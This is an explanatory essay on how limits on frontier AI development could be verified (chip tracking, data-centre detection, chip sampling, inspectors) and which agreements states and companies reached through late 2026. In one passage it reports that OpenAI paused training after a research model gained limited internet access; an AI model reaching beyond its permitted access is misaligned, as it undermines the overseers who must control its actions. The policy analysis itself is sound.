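Advanced chips are the easiest thing to count because only a few companies can make them, but they are harder to track once sold. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. A single cluster of 140,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 100 days. Nobody could confidently verify compliance with a strict limit on compute while that many chips were missing.

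Chips can help to reveal their own location. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that does this by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a distant server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it would not show what the chip is computing.

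Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 150 megawatts, and satellites can see its cooling equipment and power lines. A state could split a training run among smaller sites, though each would still need power and fast connections to the others. A more serious problem is that training and serving customers look alike from above. Even the pattern of calculation may not distinguish them, since reinforcement learning, like serving customers, consists largely of generating answers.

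Inspectors need access to the site or its records to learn what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the saved copies match the training run the company declared. If 3% of the chips took part in a secret run, examining 100 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. The method relies on hardware that the owner can't tamper with and an accurate list of chips to sample from. No agreement between states uses it yet.

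Inspectors inside a company can see much more than outsiders can, including how it uses a model before release. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access is possible, although the company's redactions show that little of what inspectors learn may reach the public. A Chinese company would be even less willing to admit American inspectors, and vice versa. States might accept inspectors from neutral countries, or inspectors who could run agreed checks without copying a model.

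Current methods could therefore help verify a ban on very large training runs, once states had accounted for most of their chips. These methods couldn't verify a waiting period from outside, because a company can use a new model for research without building anything visible. Amodei's plan suits a single country with strong regulators. For rivals who don't trust each other, a crude limit on the size of training runs is more suitable, even though size is a worse measure of danger.

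Verification will take years to improve, which is a reason to start working on it before anyone has agreed on limits. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop verification technology together.

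### What states and companies have agreed

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Limit on development | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | None | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | None on speed or size | Internal teams, outside auditors and company boards |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No common limit | Outside testers "where appropriate" |
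| OpenAI's pauses, August to October 2026 | OpenAI | Temporary halts | OpenAI |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | None announced | Nobody yet |

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that many AI risks are international and need cooperation. Its signatories therefore accepted the first test, but they didn't commit to any restraints or outside checks.

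The White House Accord does more to address the second test, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed it. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter. A company could comply fully and still race, because the accord doesn't limit the size of training runs or the use of AI to build better AI.

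The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the signers in Paris. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement also fails the second test. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The other arrangements lack what he called for, but he has no power to make states agree to it. Officials also said that members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade group, had reached a consensus on using AI safely (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use,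 China’s Chen Xu says*), but this does not limit building it.

OpenAI has twice paused work on its models. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so a company can comply with a pause almost at once. But neither pause required anything of OpenAI's rivals, and both were short enough that OpenAI risked little by acting alone.

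The arrangement between the United States and China matters most because they are the two states whose restraint would make a difference. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

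It isn't clear whether the next round of the dialogue, due in November, took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Shenzhen summit on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", though Trump said they hadn't discussed what superintelligence means. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the summit.

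US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has explained who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert. The channel doesn't restrain anyone, and it depends on each side noticing its own incidents promptly, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

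A channel could still lead to something stronger. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one of them fails to report. Neither country would have to slow down or admit inspectors, and each could see whether the other keeps small promises before they attempt a larger one.
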